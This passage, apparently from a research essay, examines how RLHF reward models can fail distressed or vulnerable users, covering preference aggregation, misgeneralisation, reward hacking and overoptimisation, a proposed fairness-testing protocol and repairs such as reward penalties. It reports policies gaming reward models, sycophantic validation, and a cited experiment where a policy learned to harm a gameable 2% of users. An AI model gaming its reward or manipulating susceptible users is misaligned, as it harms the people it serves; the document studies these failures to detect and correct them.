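If every distressed user's prompt showed their distress, the reward model could learn to prefer B for those prompts and A for the rest. The claim that one function can't represent many people therefore applies mainly to people whose prompts look alike. But when only some distressed users show their distress, the training signal can get worse for those who don't. If half of them show it, A wins 90 of every 95 comparisons on the remaining prompts, and its lead there grows from 2.2 to 2.9, even though A is still slightly worse than B on average for the users who send those prompts.

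#### How the scores add up the votes

With more than two answers, the result is less like a simple majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data in which every pair of answers comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count. Up to a rescaling, this is an answer's average chance of beating each of the others:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

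where $n$ is the number of answers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival ranked below them.

Borda counts depend on which other answers are in the pool. If the pool also contains nine poor answers, each worth −1 to everyone, A beats each of its ten rivals 90% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.90. B beats A only 10% of the time but always beats the nine poor answers, so its count is higher, at (0.1 + 9)/10, or 0.91. With seven poor answers, A would still be ahead. Distressed users would get the better answer only because the developers happened to include enough poor answers in the pool.

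*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists a related weakness of Borda-like scoring, which can miss an answer that beats every other head-to-head. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that RLHF avoids this weakness if a single person labels each comparison. In the example, though, A beats every other answer, so avoiding the weakness would harm the distressed minority.

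Borda counts also treat a group's last-placed answer the same whether it is worth −2 or −20 to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when hidden context causes the same kind of random variation for every answer. That assumption is reasonable for careless mistakes, but it fails when one answer is harmless to most people and very harmful to a few.

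#### When the rare value is good

Rare benefits can get lost in the same way. In an example from Casper and colleagues, one kind of action is worth 1, and evaluators always recognise this. Another kind is worth 10, but evaluators overlook its value in 60% of cases and judge it to be worth 0. Even on those judgements the second kind averages 4, yet the first wins 60% of comparisons and gets a Bradley-Terry lead of about 0.4. Comparisons favour the action that wins more often, even when the other is better on average. A referral to a free debt adviser may be of the second kind, since raters who have never needed one can easily miss its value.

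Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how large such losses can become. They describe RLHF as fitting the preferences of a "mythical" user who best explains everyone's choices. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average value a policy could have achieved divided by the average value the trained policy does achieve, in the worst case. Values run from 0 to 1, and a number $s$ describes how reliably people choose what they value more. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

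$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

At $s = 10$ this is about 5, so users might get a fifth of the value they could have had. The proof uses a small minority that greatly values one answer and a majority that slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every answer wins half its comparisons, so it is impossible to identify from the data which one the minority needs.

RLHF can do much worse than this bound, because its distortion can grow exponentially with $s$ when the policy has to stay close to the base policy. Nash learning, an alternative, matches the bound exactly. It does not use scores, and looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other allowed policy.

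However, low distortion doesn't guarantee good treatment of a minority. When utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, A averages 0.90 and B about 0.95, a ratio of only 1.06. Without constraints, Nash learning would also select A, since A wins 90% of the time.

As of 2026, the case against pooling everyone's preferences still rests partly on an analogy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) invokes Arrow's theorem, which proves that no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't directly apply to RLHF. The 90/10 example supports the case without relying on the theorem. Proposed remedies include reward models that output a range of values and MaxMin-RLHF, which optimises for the worst-off group.

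### Wrong lessons from correct labels

A reward model can learn the wrong rule even if no rater makes a mistake, for instance when warmth always accompanies good advice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) measured the effect of this kind of overlap in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*. They took answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated every preference label from a fixed formula that combined the two scores. In one training set the scores had a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset.

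The resulting reward model ranked 67.8% of new pairs correctly when the correlation held and 59.7% when it was negative. A reward model trained without any correlation also did worse on the second test, at 64.5%, so the correlation explains only about five points of the drop. Vulnerable users may often be in the second situation, where qualities that usually go together conflict. For the girl recovering from anorexia, an answer that follows her request closely may be the unsafe one.

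Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also identify a problem with letting people rate answers to their own prompts. Medical experts ask specialised questions and like technical answers, so a reward model can't easily learn from their ratings whether jargon suits the question or the reader. Similarly, if most people who write in distress and rate the answers want comfort, the data provide little information about distressed people who want a plan.

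They tested this on HH-RLHF, adding synthetic labels so that every pair of answers had one verdict for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They told the reward models which standard to apply. When each standard had appeared in training only with its own kind of prompt, all three designs they tried scored just below 55% when the standards were swapped, barely better than guessing. Accuracy rose as the training data mixed standards and prompt types more.

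Their preferred remedy is to assign prompts to raters at random. Raters' tastes would then no longer be correlated with the prompts they rate, but this would disadvantage vulnerable users, because a stranger would judge the response instead of the woman in debt.

Casper and colleagues call misgeneralisation a borderline case of a fundamental problem, because better sampling helps but no finite sample covers everything users might write. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models that still rely on predictive shortcuts and says limited preference data can't separate the true reward from wrong alternatives.

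### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score in ways that don't serve the real goal. If the real goal suffers as the score rises, researchers speak of overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the first systematic measurement. Real human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised against those, and checked the results with the gold model. Its score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N the curve was

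$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the base policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $d = a/2b$.

An average curve can hide an earlier peak for a small group. Suppose $a$ is 1 for everyone, but $b$ is 0.2 for most users and 0.5 for a vulnerable 10% whose needs the reward model captures less well. The average peaks at $d \approx 2.2$, roughly best-of-300. By then most users have gained 1.2 points, while the vulnerable group has passed its peak and is 0.2 points below where it started. These values of $b$ are invented, and nobody seems to have measured such curves separately for vulnerable users. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a policy learned to harm the gameable 2% of users, which shows that the gap can be much wider.

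More preference data should delay the peak, but it is hard to say by how much. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the 2022 researchers varied the amount of data but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't calculate how many comparisons from distressed users would be enough.

Not every error in a reward model leads to hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that some errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the policy almost never gives, and that others help. If the base policy often gives a mediocre answer, training can stall on that answer for a long time, and scoring it too low can push the policy towards something better. Generic reassurance might be such an answer, in which case a reward model that undervalues it could appear to disfavour distressed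 users and still lead the policy to more useful replies. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, and nobody has tested whether the effect occurs with distressed users.

### Judging a reward model

Evaluating reward models is the only one of the five problems that Casper and colleagues call tractable, because developers can pay for thorough tests. They add that it is still difficult because the true reward is usually unknown, so developers train a policy and ask people whether they like its answers. The reward model was trained on the same kind of signal, so the evaluation and the reward model can fail together. OpenAI's user trial of the GPT-4o update had this weakness.

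Better benchmarks have helped in ordinary cases. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that a reward model's benchmark score strongly predicts its performance in best-of-N sampling. Results after RLHF also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family, so the reward model's score alone can't settle how it will behave in training. Shang and colleagues developed versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to errors likely to harm training. These usually tracked the trained policy's performance better than standard accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

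Tests of how well reward models adapt to individuals are weaker still. Ma and colleagues compared how two older personalised benchmarks ranked six reward models with how well those models worked in use. The rank correlations were 0.09 for both benchmarks with best-of-N, and 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO, so the benchmarks were almost no help in predicting which reward model would work best.

A benchmark's overall accuracy can also hide failures on small groups. If 20 of its 1,000 pairs come from distressed users, a reward model could get all 20 wrong and lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. Testing that group separately would reveal the errors, and mostly requires money and test design. Finding out what is good for these users is harder. Even the clinicians who compared replies for OpenAI often disagreed, so calling the problem "tractable" looks optimistic for this group.

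### Whether "fundamental" has held up

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) go further than the catalogue. In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, they argue that no RLHF system can at once represent diverse values, be practical to train, and withstand attacks or changed conditions. By their calculation, representing the whole world's values while withstanding such changes would take a number of operations that grows exponentially with the complexity of the context. They conclude that developers should choose openly which of the three goals to relax, for example by representing only a core set of values.

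Sahoo and colleagues' argument is less relevant to vulnerable users than it first appears, because they count a policy as representative if the system correctly estimates its average value across people. A policy that does well on average but ruins a few lives could meet that definition. They also say that current systems use only 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, although the HH-RLHF dataset alone has 160,800.

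The claim that reward hacking is unavoidable has a firmer but limited mathematical basis. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems from a 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues, which defines a stand-in reward as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. The first theorem shows that when training can adjust a policy continuously, every stand-in is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. It doesn't show that training will run into the reversed pair. Under the second theorem, when developers choose from a finite list of policies, a useful stand-in that isn't hackable exists, apart from a degenerate case that the 2026 paper corrects, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

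Recent work on capable models tends towards pessimism about reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats hacking as an inevitable result of compressing a complex goal into a simpler measure. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from experiments in small simulated worlds that hacking is a structural consequence of optimising such measures with capable models. However, Shang and colleagues found that an imperfect reward can sometimes train a better policy than the true reward would in the same time.

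Casper and colleagues are more cautious than their labels suggest. In their appendix, they call two of the four "fundamental" reward-model problems marginal and describe the problem of a diverse society as a limit of AI alignment itself. They say only that reward hacking will always be possible.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as RLHF. Their definition requires a reward model, so it excludes Nash learning, even though Nash learning uses the same human comparisons. It includes numerical ratings, which in principle would solve the 90/10 example. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to people's actual values, instead of to their choices, recovers the average of −1.1. In practice, such ratings can be noisy, as with the person who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. Distressed users would also have to know, when they rate an answer, how much it will hurt them.

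Perfect ratings would still leave a moral choice. If A were worth −8 to distressed users instead of −20, it would average +0.1, and a perfectly accurate reward model would favour giving A to everyone whose prompt looked the same. Whether developers use RLHF or another training method, someone has to decide whether a small benefit to nine people justifies a serious harm to the tenth.

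## How to test whether a reward model treats vulnerable users fairly

Anyone testing a reward model for fairness must first decide what fair treatment means. Researchers have used several definitions, and a reward model can satisfy one but not another.

### Four criteria compared

The strictest criterion is the state-invariance rule of Harry and colleagues, under which an answer gets the same score whoever asks. Song and colleagues require only that the average score be the same for each group's own prompts when the answers are equally good. Li and colleagues compared how often a reward model ranks two answers in the order that members of each group preferred. A fourth criterion looks at what serves users instead of what they prefer. For a group $g$, define the ranking accuracy as

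$$A(g) = P\big(r(x,y^+) > r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $x$ is a prompt from someone in the group, $y^+$ is the answer that would serve that person better and $y^-$ is the other answer. The criterion requires this accuracy to be about the same for every group.

The choice matters most when users approve of answers that harm them. Take gamblers who ask whether to place one more bet. Gameable users approve of an encouraging reply and the others approve of an honest one, but the honest reply serves them all better. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to the reply it favours and 0 to the other. Three possible reward models then do as follows:

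| Reward model | Equal scores | Equal means (over both replies) | Equal agreement | Equal ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the honest reply for everyone | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Favours whichever reply the user approves of | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Favours the honest reply, but takes 5 points off both replies for gameable users | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The equal-agreement test passes only one reward model, and that model would teach a policy to encourage gameable gamblers. The equal-means test also passes that model, and it fails the reward model with a harmless score offset.

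The equal-scores test does better here, since it fails the reward model that rewards pandering to gameable users. But it also fails the model with the harmless offset, and it would require the same ranking of diet advice for the girl recovering from anorexia as for everyone else. Song and colleagues point out that a model can pass tests that swap one group for another by ignoring who is asking. A change in score is therefore a reason to investigate, but it is a fault only if the cue shouldn't affect the ranking.

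Ranking accuracy is therefore the best basis for a verdict, but equal accuracy across groups is not enough. A test that required only equality would pass a reward model that ranks 60% of pairs correctly for everyone and fail one that ranks 80% correctly for most users and 75% for vulnerable users, even though the second is more accurate for both groups. Testers should therefore also set a minimum accuracy for each group. Because accuracy counts every mistake equally, they should report separately on pairs in which the worse answer could do serious harm.

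Somebody also has to judge which answers serve the user. On matters of taste, such as whether to use a list, the user's own choice is the best evidence. Experts are more useful when the harm comes later or is hard to see, but they can mistake an unusual choice for a bad one. For example, the woman with the credit card debt may have a good reason to keep some savings within reach. Experts who rank answers for her should start from her aims, and overrule her preference only where the answer she prefers would hurt her in a way she couldn't easily foresee.

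The benchmark of Ma and colleagues tests something close to the first kind of judgement, because each pair contains two good answers but only one suits the particular user. Human raters gave the better-fitting answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes and the others about 1.5, while the scores for factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness were much closer. The best scorer they tested, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, had a highest accuracy of 75.94% in any subject area. However, it had no information about the user, so its mistakes are not evidence of unfairness. A fairness test has to separate mistakes a reward model makes because it lacks information about the user from mistakes it makes by using that information badly.

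### Why the judge must know the user

Kempermann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a judge who doesn't know the user will miss harm. They covered eight themes in finance and health, including debt, home buying, stress and substance use. For each theme they used six questions, which GPT-4o had written from the Reddit posts, and three of the professionals' invented clients at each level of vulnerability. With and without a client's profile, the AI judge, o3, estimated how likely and how severe any harm would be and how good each answer's safeguards were, then combined these into its safety rating. The table shows the range of average ratings for the three chatbots:

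| Topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.6–5.0 | 5.4–5.8 | 4.4–4.9 | 2.9–3.2 |
| Health | 5.0–5.1 | 5.1–5.4 | 4.0–4.5 | 2.8–3.0 |

The answers were the same in every column, so a rating for a generic user was slightly too harsh for secure clients and too generous for the most vulnerable ones.

The instructions may explain some of this spread, because they allowed o3 to add a point for low-vulnerability clients and subtract one for high-vulnerability clients. If o3 subtracted the full point every time, a drop of 0.8 to 1.2 points would remain for the most vulnerable. The medium group is a better check, because the instructions allowed no adjustment for it. Its ratings for health advice still fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points, but its ratings for financial advice hardly changed.

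All of these ratings come from an AI judge that the researchers refined on trial examples but never checked against experts. The instructions for rating a particular client told o3 to look for risks in the client's finances, health, education and social support, which may have made it more pessimistic. The results are good evidence that the profile matters, but not that 3 out of 7 is the right rating.

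Adding the missing facts about the client to the prompt, as a user might, closed only part of the gap. To choose those facts for their second study, Kempermann and colleagues asked ten professionals per theme to rank the 14 client characteristics by their relevance to safe advice. They also asked 100 regular chatbot users per theme which ones they would be likely to mention, and then tested the top one, three or five facts from each ranking.

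The two rankings agreed well, sharing an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for finance, and the choice of ranking made no significant difference. For high-vulnerability clients with financial questions, adding the professionals' top five facts to the prompt reduced the average gap between the ratings with and without a profile from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9. For health questions, the gap fell from just over 2 points to about 1.3–1.4. Real users might disclose less than the participants said they would. The professionals also disagreed about which facts matter in some areas. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their rankings scored 0.84 for debt but only 0.15 for substance use.

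The judge of a reward model's test answers needs to see the user's profile, even when the prompt reveals none of it. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), the model gets an image and a question that both look harmless, and only the evaluators see the user's age, health or emotional state. In this kind of test, a good answer may ask about the user or warn people for whom the advice would be dangerous. If the prompt does contain the relevant fact and the reward model still ranks the answers wrongly, missing information can't explain the error.

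### What a high benchmark rank can hide

Standard benchmarks such as RewardBench are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned existing tests of safety, morality, ethics and stereotyping into pairs of answers, then ran 27 models on them. Among the 24 models with a RewardBench score, those with higher scores tended to do better on safety, morality and ethics (a rank correlation of 0.80) and at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes (0.56 and 0.52). But the score had no such relation to gender stereotyping (−0.37, not statistically significant) or to the size of the preference between otherwise identical sentences about men and women (−0.09).

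Averages hid some of the bias. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the sentence that went against a stereotype higher 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral, but the figure was 57% for race, 60% for religion, 42% for occupations and 36% for gender. ArmoRM scored "he" and "she" almost equally in one test, but in another it scored the stereotyped sentence about gender higher two times in three.

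Some models avoided stereotypes even when the alternative was irrelevant. InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotyped one 56% of the time. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, the model behaved like the others they studied closely. Prompt wording had an even larger effect on INF-ORM-70B, the model with the highest RewardBench score. Its accuracy on one set of everyday moral judgements rose from 39% to over 99% when the prompt made the task clear.

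Highly ranked reward models appeared to do better on race and religion, but this advantage disappeared in comparisons of models from the same base family, so the base model may explain it better than benchmark quality does. These results concern stereotypes in the answers, not who the user is, and the researchers did not test how the biases affect a policy. But if a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee the absence of gender stereotypes, which researchers have studied for years, it is unlikely to guarantee fair treatment of users in distress.

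### Why one kind of cue is not enough

A tester can signal who the user is with a name, a direct statement or the user's own writing, and the choice of signal can change the test's conclusion. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six such cues for age, gender and race in seven language models. The models answered 1,666 questions on topics such as medical care, salaries and personal disputes. The researchers looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and characteristic.

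A name in the system prompt produced a significant difference in 1 of the 24 cases. A direct statement in the user's message, such as "I am 27 years old", did so in 20. Conversation histories written by real people, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, did so in 9. Another cue led to exactly the same differences between groups in only 2 of those 9 cases. For some tasks, the direction of the difference between Black and White users depended on whether the model saw a conversation history or a direct statement.

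These were finished language models, and none of the cues concerned distress or schooling. The conversation histories also differed in topic, so some of their effect may not come from identity. Still, a reward-model test that relied on direct statements might find a bias that seldom affects real users, while one that relied on names might miss a bias that does affect them.

Testers also need to know how a reward model reacts to extra text of any kind. In *Reward Auditor* (2025), Zang, Wei and colleagues added a random username to the end of ordinary chat prompts and measured each model's confidence in the better answer, meaning the Bradley-Terry probability that this answer beats the worse one. The username significantly lowered that confidence in 12 of 26 models, and a meaningless web link did so in 13. If a sentence about panic lowers a reward model's confidence by the same amount as a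 random link, the model is fragile but not specifically unfair to people who panic.

### Criteria written by clinicians

Clinicians can say in detail what a good answer to a distressed user should contain. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own list of weighted criteria (6,901 in total), such as recognising the danger or naming a suitable source of help. A language model drafted most of the lists from clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added 1,731 of their own.

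Of 25 finished models, the median met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88.4%. Models were better at avoiding harmful content than at taking action. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one criterion about sources of help 35.3% of the time. In a sample of those conversations, the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of cases, so the usual fault was incomplete or generic guidance.

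Three language models decided by majority vote whether each answer met each criterion. On a sample of 75 conversations, their verdicts agreed with those of individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another. This comparison is a much stronger check than the o3 ratings had.

Another experiment shows why an AI judge needs such criteria. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion alongside a reply that met it. Models could usually tell which reply met the criterion when they were shown it, but they usually didn't rate that reply as better when they weren't. This pattern accounted for 85% of the weight the models had lost. Some of it was due to the particular successful reply used, since replacing that reply with another model's successful reply raised the share of choices against the models' own replies from 10.4% to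 34.0%. An AI judge with no criteria would therefore tend to approve of the same omissions models make, and a reward model trained on its comparisons might learn to do so too.

Longer replies have more chances to meet clinicians' criteria, and adjusting for length moved the top model from first place to seventh. The criteria's weights reflect priorities within one conversation, so testers can't use them to compare the severity of harm between conversations. The total score was only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

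Experts may not even agree on what kind of crisis, if any, a user is in. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) asked four experts to sort 206 messages into six types of mental health crisis or none, and the experts agreed only moderately (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The paper's scale for rating answers is useful because it separates kindness from help. An answer to someone in a panic gets 3 out of 5 if it validates the distress but offers no breathing exercise, reassurance or further support. This would matter for the panicking student, because a reward model could easily give a high score to an answer that is only kind.

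### A protocol

No published study combines all these elements. The test below is one way to combine them. Before running it, researchers would fix the groups, the main measure and the smallest difference that matters (here 5 percentage points of ranking accuracy).

1. Write each question in four versions. One has no cue. One has a natural cue, such as "sorry, I've been up since four going over these numbers". One states the condition directly, as in "I have an anxiety disorder". The last has an irrelevant remark of similar length, perhaps about repainting the kitchen. Use several wordings of each, and take the natural cues from real messages where possible. No result at this step can count as unfair, but if readers can't recognise the user's state from the natural version, the test will not measure a reaction to it.

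2. Collect about eight answers of similar length to each question, some written with the cue in view and some without. Several experts who can see the user's full profile then rank the answers for that user without knowing the reward model's scores. The result is unfair if the reward model's ranking accuracy is at least 5 points lower with a natural or stated cue than with the irrelevant remark. If accuracy falls equally with all three, the reward model handles extra text badly. Low accuracy only where the prompt lacks a fact that the experts could see points to missing information.

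3. Measure how the cue changes the score difference between two answers:

$$\delta = \big[r(x_c,y_1) - r(x_c,y_2)\big] - \big[r(x_0,y_1) - r(x_0,y_2)\big]$$

Here $x_c$ is the prompt with the cue and $x_0$ the prompt with the irrelevant remark. If the cue shifts both answers' scores equally, $\delta = 0$. If panic changes answer A's lead over answer B from 0.8 to −0.4, $\delta$ is −1.2, and training at β = 1 would cut the odds of A relative to B to 30% of what they would otherwise be. A consistent shift towards the worse answer is unfair if the experts' ranking doesn't depend on the cue. If the experts reverse their ranking, as they might for the girl recovering from anorexia, it is unfair if the scores don't reverse too.

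4. Draw answers from one policy and apply best-of-N with N at 1, 4, 16 and 64. Have experts, or an AI judge checked against them, rate the selected answers for each user. The result is unfair if quality rises with N for most users but stays flat or falls for a vulnerable group. Testing several values of N matters because quality may peak earlier for a vulnerable group.

5. Train two copies of a small policy from the same starting point, with user cues in the training prompts. For one copy, the reward model sees the cues. For the other, remove them before scoring. Repeat with several random seeds. If the first copy serves vulnerable users worse than the second by more than a preset margin, the reward model's reaction to the cues has done harm. If both copies get worse for these users, the cause is a general flaw in the reward or in the training.

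6. Report every group separately, along with important overlaps such as distressed users with limited English. A serious failure in one group is unfair even if the average over all users improves.

The last two kinds of evidence in the list cost more than ranking tests, but skipping the training run would be risky. Zang and colleagues trained policies with ten reward models on ordinary prompts and on prompts and answers with added noise. The reward models that did worse in their ranking test tended to produce policies whose performance fell more with the noise, with a rank correlation of −0.88. But the researchers had picked five reward models with low risk and five with high risk, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate a correlation. Ma and colleagues found much weaker links between ranking accuracy and results after optimisation.

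### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly for most users and 75% for distressed users. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a tester needs this many independent pairs from each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85\times 0.3475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}090$$

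Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. Ma and colleagues' benchmark is about this size, with 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area, enough to estimate each accuracy to within roughly 3 percentage points.

If the experts make mistakes in their rankings, the test needs more pairs. For example, if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, true accuracies of 80% and 75% appear as 74% and 70%, and detecting this smaller gap takes about 1,970 pairs per group.

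Pairs are also less informative when they share a prompt. Eight answers to one question make 28 pairs, but a reward model that misinterprets the question may rank many of them wrongly. If the correlation between pairs from the same prompt is 0.1, the usual correction multiplies the required number of pairs by 1 + 27 × 0.1, or 3.7. The test then needs about 4,000 pairs per group, from roughly 145 prompts.

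Matched prompts reduce the number of answer pairs needed because the tester can compare the same pair with and without a cue that the user is vulnerable. If the cue turns a correct ranking into a wrong one for 10% of pairs and does the opposite for 5%, accuracy falls by 5 percentage points. About 470 independent pairs are enough to detect that drop.

A small test can miss a large bias, so failing to find a difference doesn't prove that a reward model is fair. The tester should instead show that the model's accuracy is at most 5 percentage points lower for vulnerable users than for other users. If the true accuracy is 80% for both groups, a one-sided test at the 2.5% level needs about 1,000 independent response pairs per group to have an 80% chance of showing this.

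Testing many groups increases the risk of wrongly finding a reward model unfair. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, a fair model has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Zang and colleagues therefore correct for the number of tests, and they fail a reward model only if the effect is both statistically significant and larger than a chosen margin.

Small groups are the hardest to test, even though they can be the easiest to harm. Williams and colleagues' policy learned to target gameable users who made up only 2% of the total. A tester who sampled prompts at random would need about 54,500 to get 1,090 from a group that size, so it makes more sense to recruit members of the group or write prompts for them. With only 200 pairs per group, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more, so a report on that group should give the margin of error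 instead of saying that the model passed.

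## Repairs to the reward and what each leaves unsolved

Once a test shows that a reward model ranks answers badly for vulnerable users, developers can correct its scores, retrain it, change how it combines people's preferences, or collect a different kind of feedback.

### A penalty on one unwanted trait

The smallest repair leaves the reward model unchanged and subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers with an unwanted trait. To work out how large the penalty has to be, Shapira and colleagues require that training not make the trait more common than it was in the base policy. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce.

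For validating answers, that policy keeps the relative probabilities of the validating answers among themselves, and likewise for all other answers. Only the total share of validating answers changes. Subtracting the same penalty λ from every validating answer has exactly this effect, because it multiplies each one's weight by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$. With $p$ as the base policy's share of validating answers, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ as the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers with and without the trait, the new share is

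$$\frac{p\,m_1e^{-\beta\lambda}}{p\,m_1e^{-\beta\lambda} + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals $p$ when $m_1e^{-\beta\lambda} = m_0$, so the smallest sufficient penalty is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the earlier example, every validating answer to a distressed user scored one point more than every other answer. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ is then $e^{\beta}$, so the penalty is 1 at any optimisation pressure. This penalty brings the validation rate back to 0.30, from 0.54 at β = 1 or 0.76 at β = 2.

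For everyone else the gap was −1, so the penalty is zero and their validation rate still falls to 0.14 at β = 1. The trained policy would still validate distressed users twice as often as other people, because the rule is designed to prevent an increase in one trait, not to equalise treatment.

A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of compute and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that keeps the average validation rate steady. The rate can still change on individual prompts. Suppose half the prompts have a gap of 2 and the other half have no gap. When β is 1, a shared penalty of about 1.2 keeps the overall rate at 30%, but validation rises to 49% on the first half and drops to 11% on the second. If the first half came from distressed users, the model would validate them more often, even though the repair was meant to prevent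 that.

The penalty also requires a reliable detector of the trait, and somebody has to identify the prompts on which validation would be wrong. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a mild endorsement. If the detector misses a third of the validating answers, a penalty of 1 at β = 1 still lets validation rise from 30% to 40%, because training favours the validating answers that the detector misses.

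Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

### Removing a bias inside the reward model

A second approach changes how the reward model computes its score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested this on five public reward models: three from Skywork's second generation, one from the Allen Institute for AI and the older DeBERTa model. They fed each model pairs of texts that differed in one trait, such as a hedged and an unhedged version of the same answer. They then averaged the difference in the network's last internal layer, which gives a direction $p$ associated with the trait. Before the model computes a score, the correction removes whatever lies along that direction:

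$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers in that layer and $p$ has length 1. Nobody has to retrain the reward model.

| Bias | What the reward models did | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | DeBERTa favoured long correct answers; several newer models marked them down | Smaller bias |
| Expressed doubt | All five preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one | Smaller bias in all five |
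| Position in a list | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the right option | Clearly smaller in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time | Less harmful agreement only at the expense of helpful agreement or with other trade-offs |
| Style of particular language models | Scores correlated weakly with how typical a text was of one model | No simple correction found |

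The researchers tested for length bias on school mathematics problems by comparing a wrong answer with a short and a long version of a correct one. The newer models' bias against long answers looks like overcorrection, since their developers had curated the training data to stop them from favouring such answers. Hedging the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

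The corrections had little effect on accuracy. Removing the length, position and doubt directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. With best-of-64 on mathematics problems, the length correction raised the share of correct answers from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The strength of the correction has to suit the model. Fein and colleagues also checked whether reward models preferred a statement of high confidence when the answer was right. For one Skywork model, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between that preference and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because those directions also held information about correctness.

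To measure agreement with users, they kept only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested nothing. The 24% to 63% are therefore cases in which a user's mistake led the model to abandon a correct ranking. Agreement is hard to remove with this correction because agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, and these models represent agreement with right and wrong users along much the same direction.

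Reactions to distress would probably be hard to remove for a similar reason. Reward models usually compute the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. A direction that encodes only whether the user sounds distressed is equally present for every answer to the prompt, so removing it subtracts the same amount from each score and leaves the ranking unchanged. A useful correction would have to target the part of the network that combines the user's distress with features of the answer, and Fein and colleagues did not test cues of this kind.

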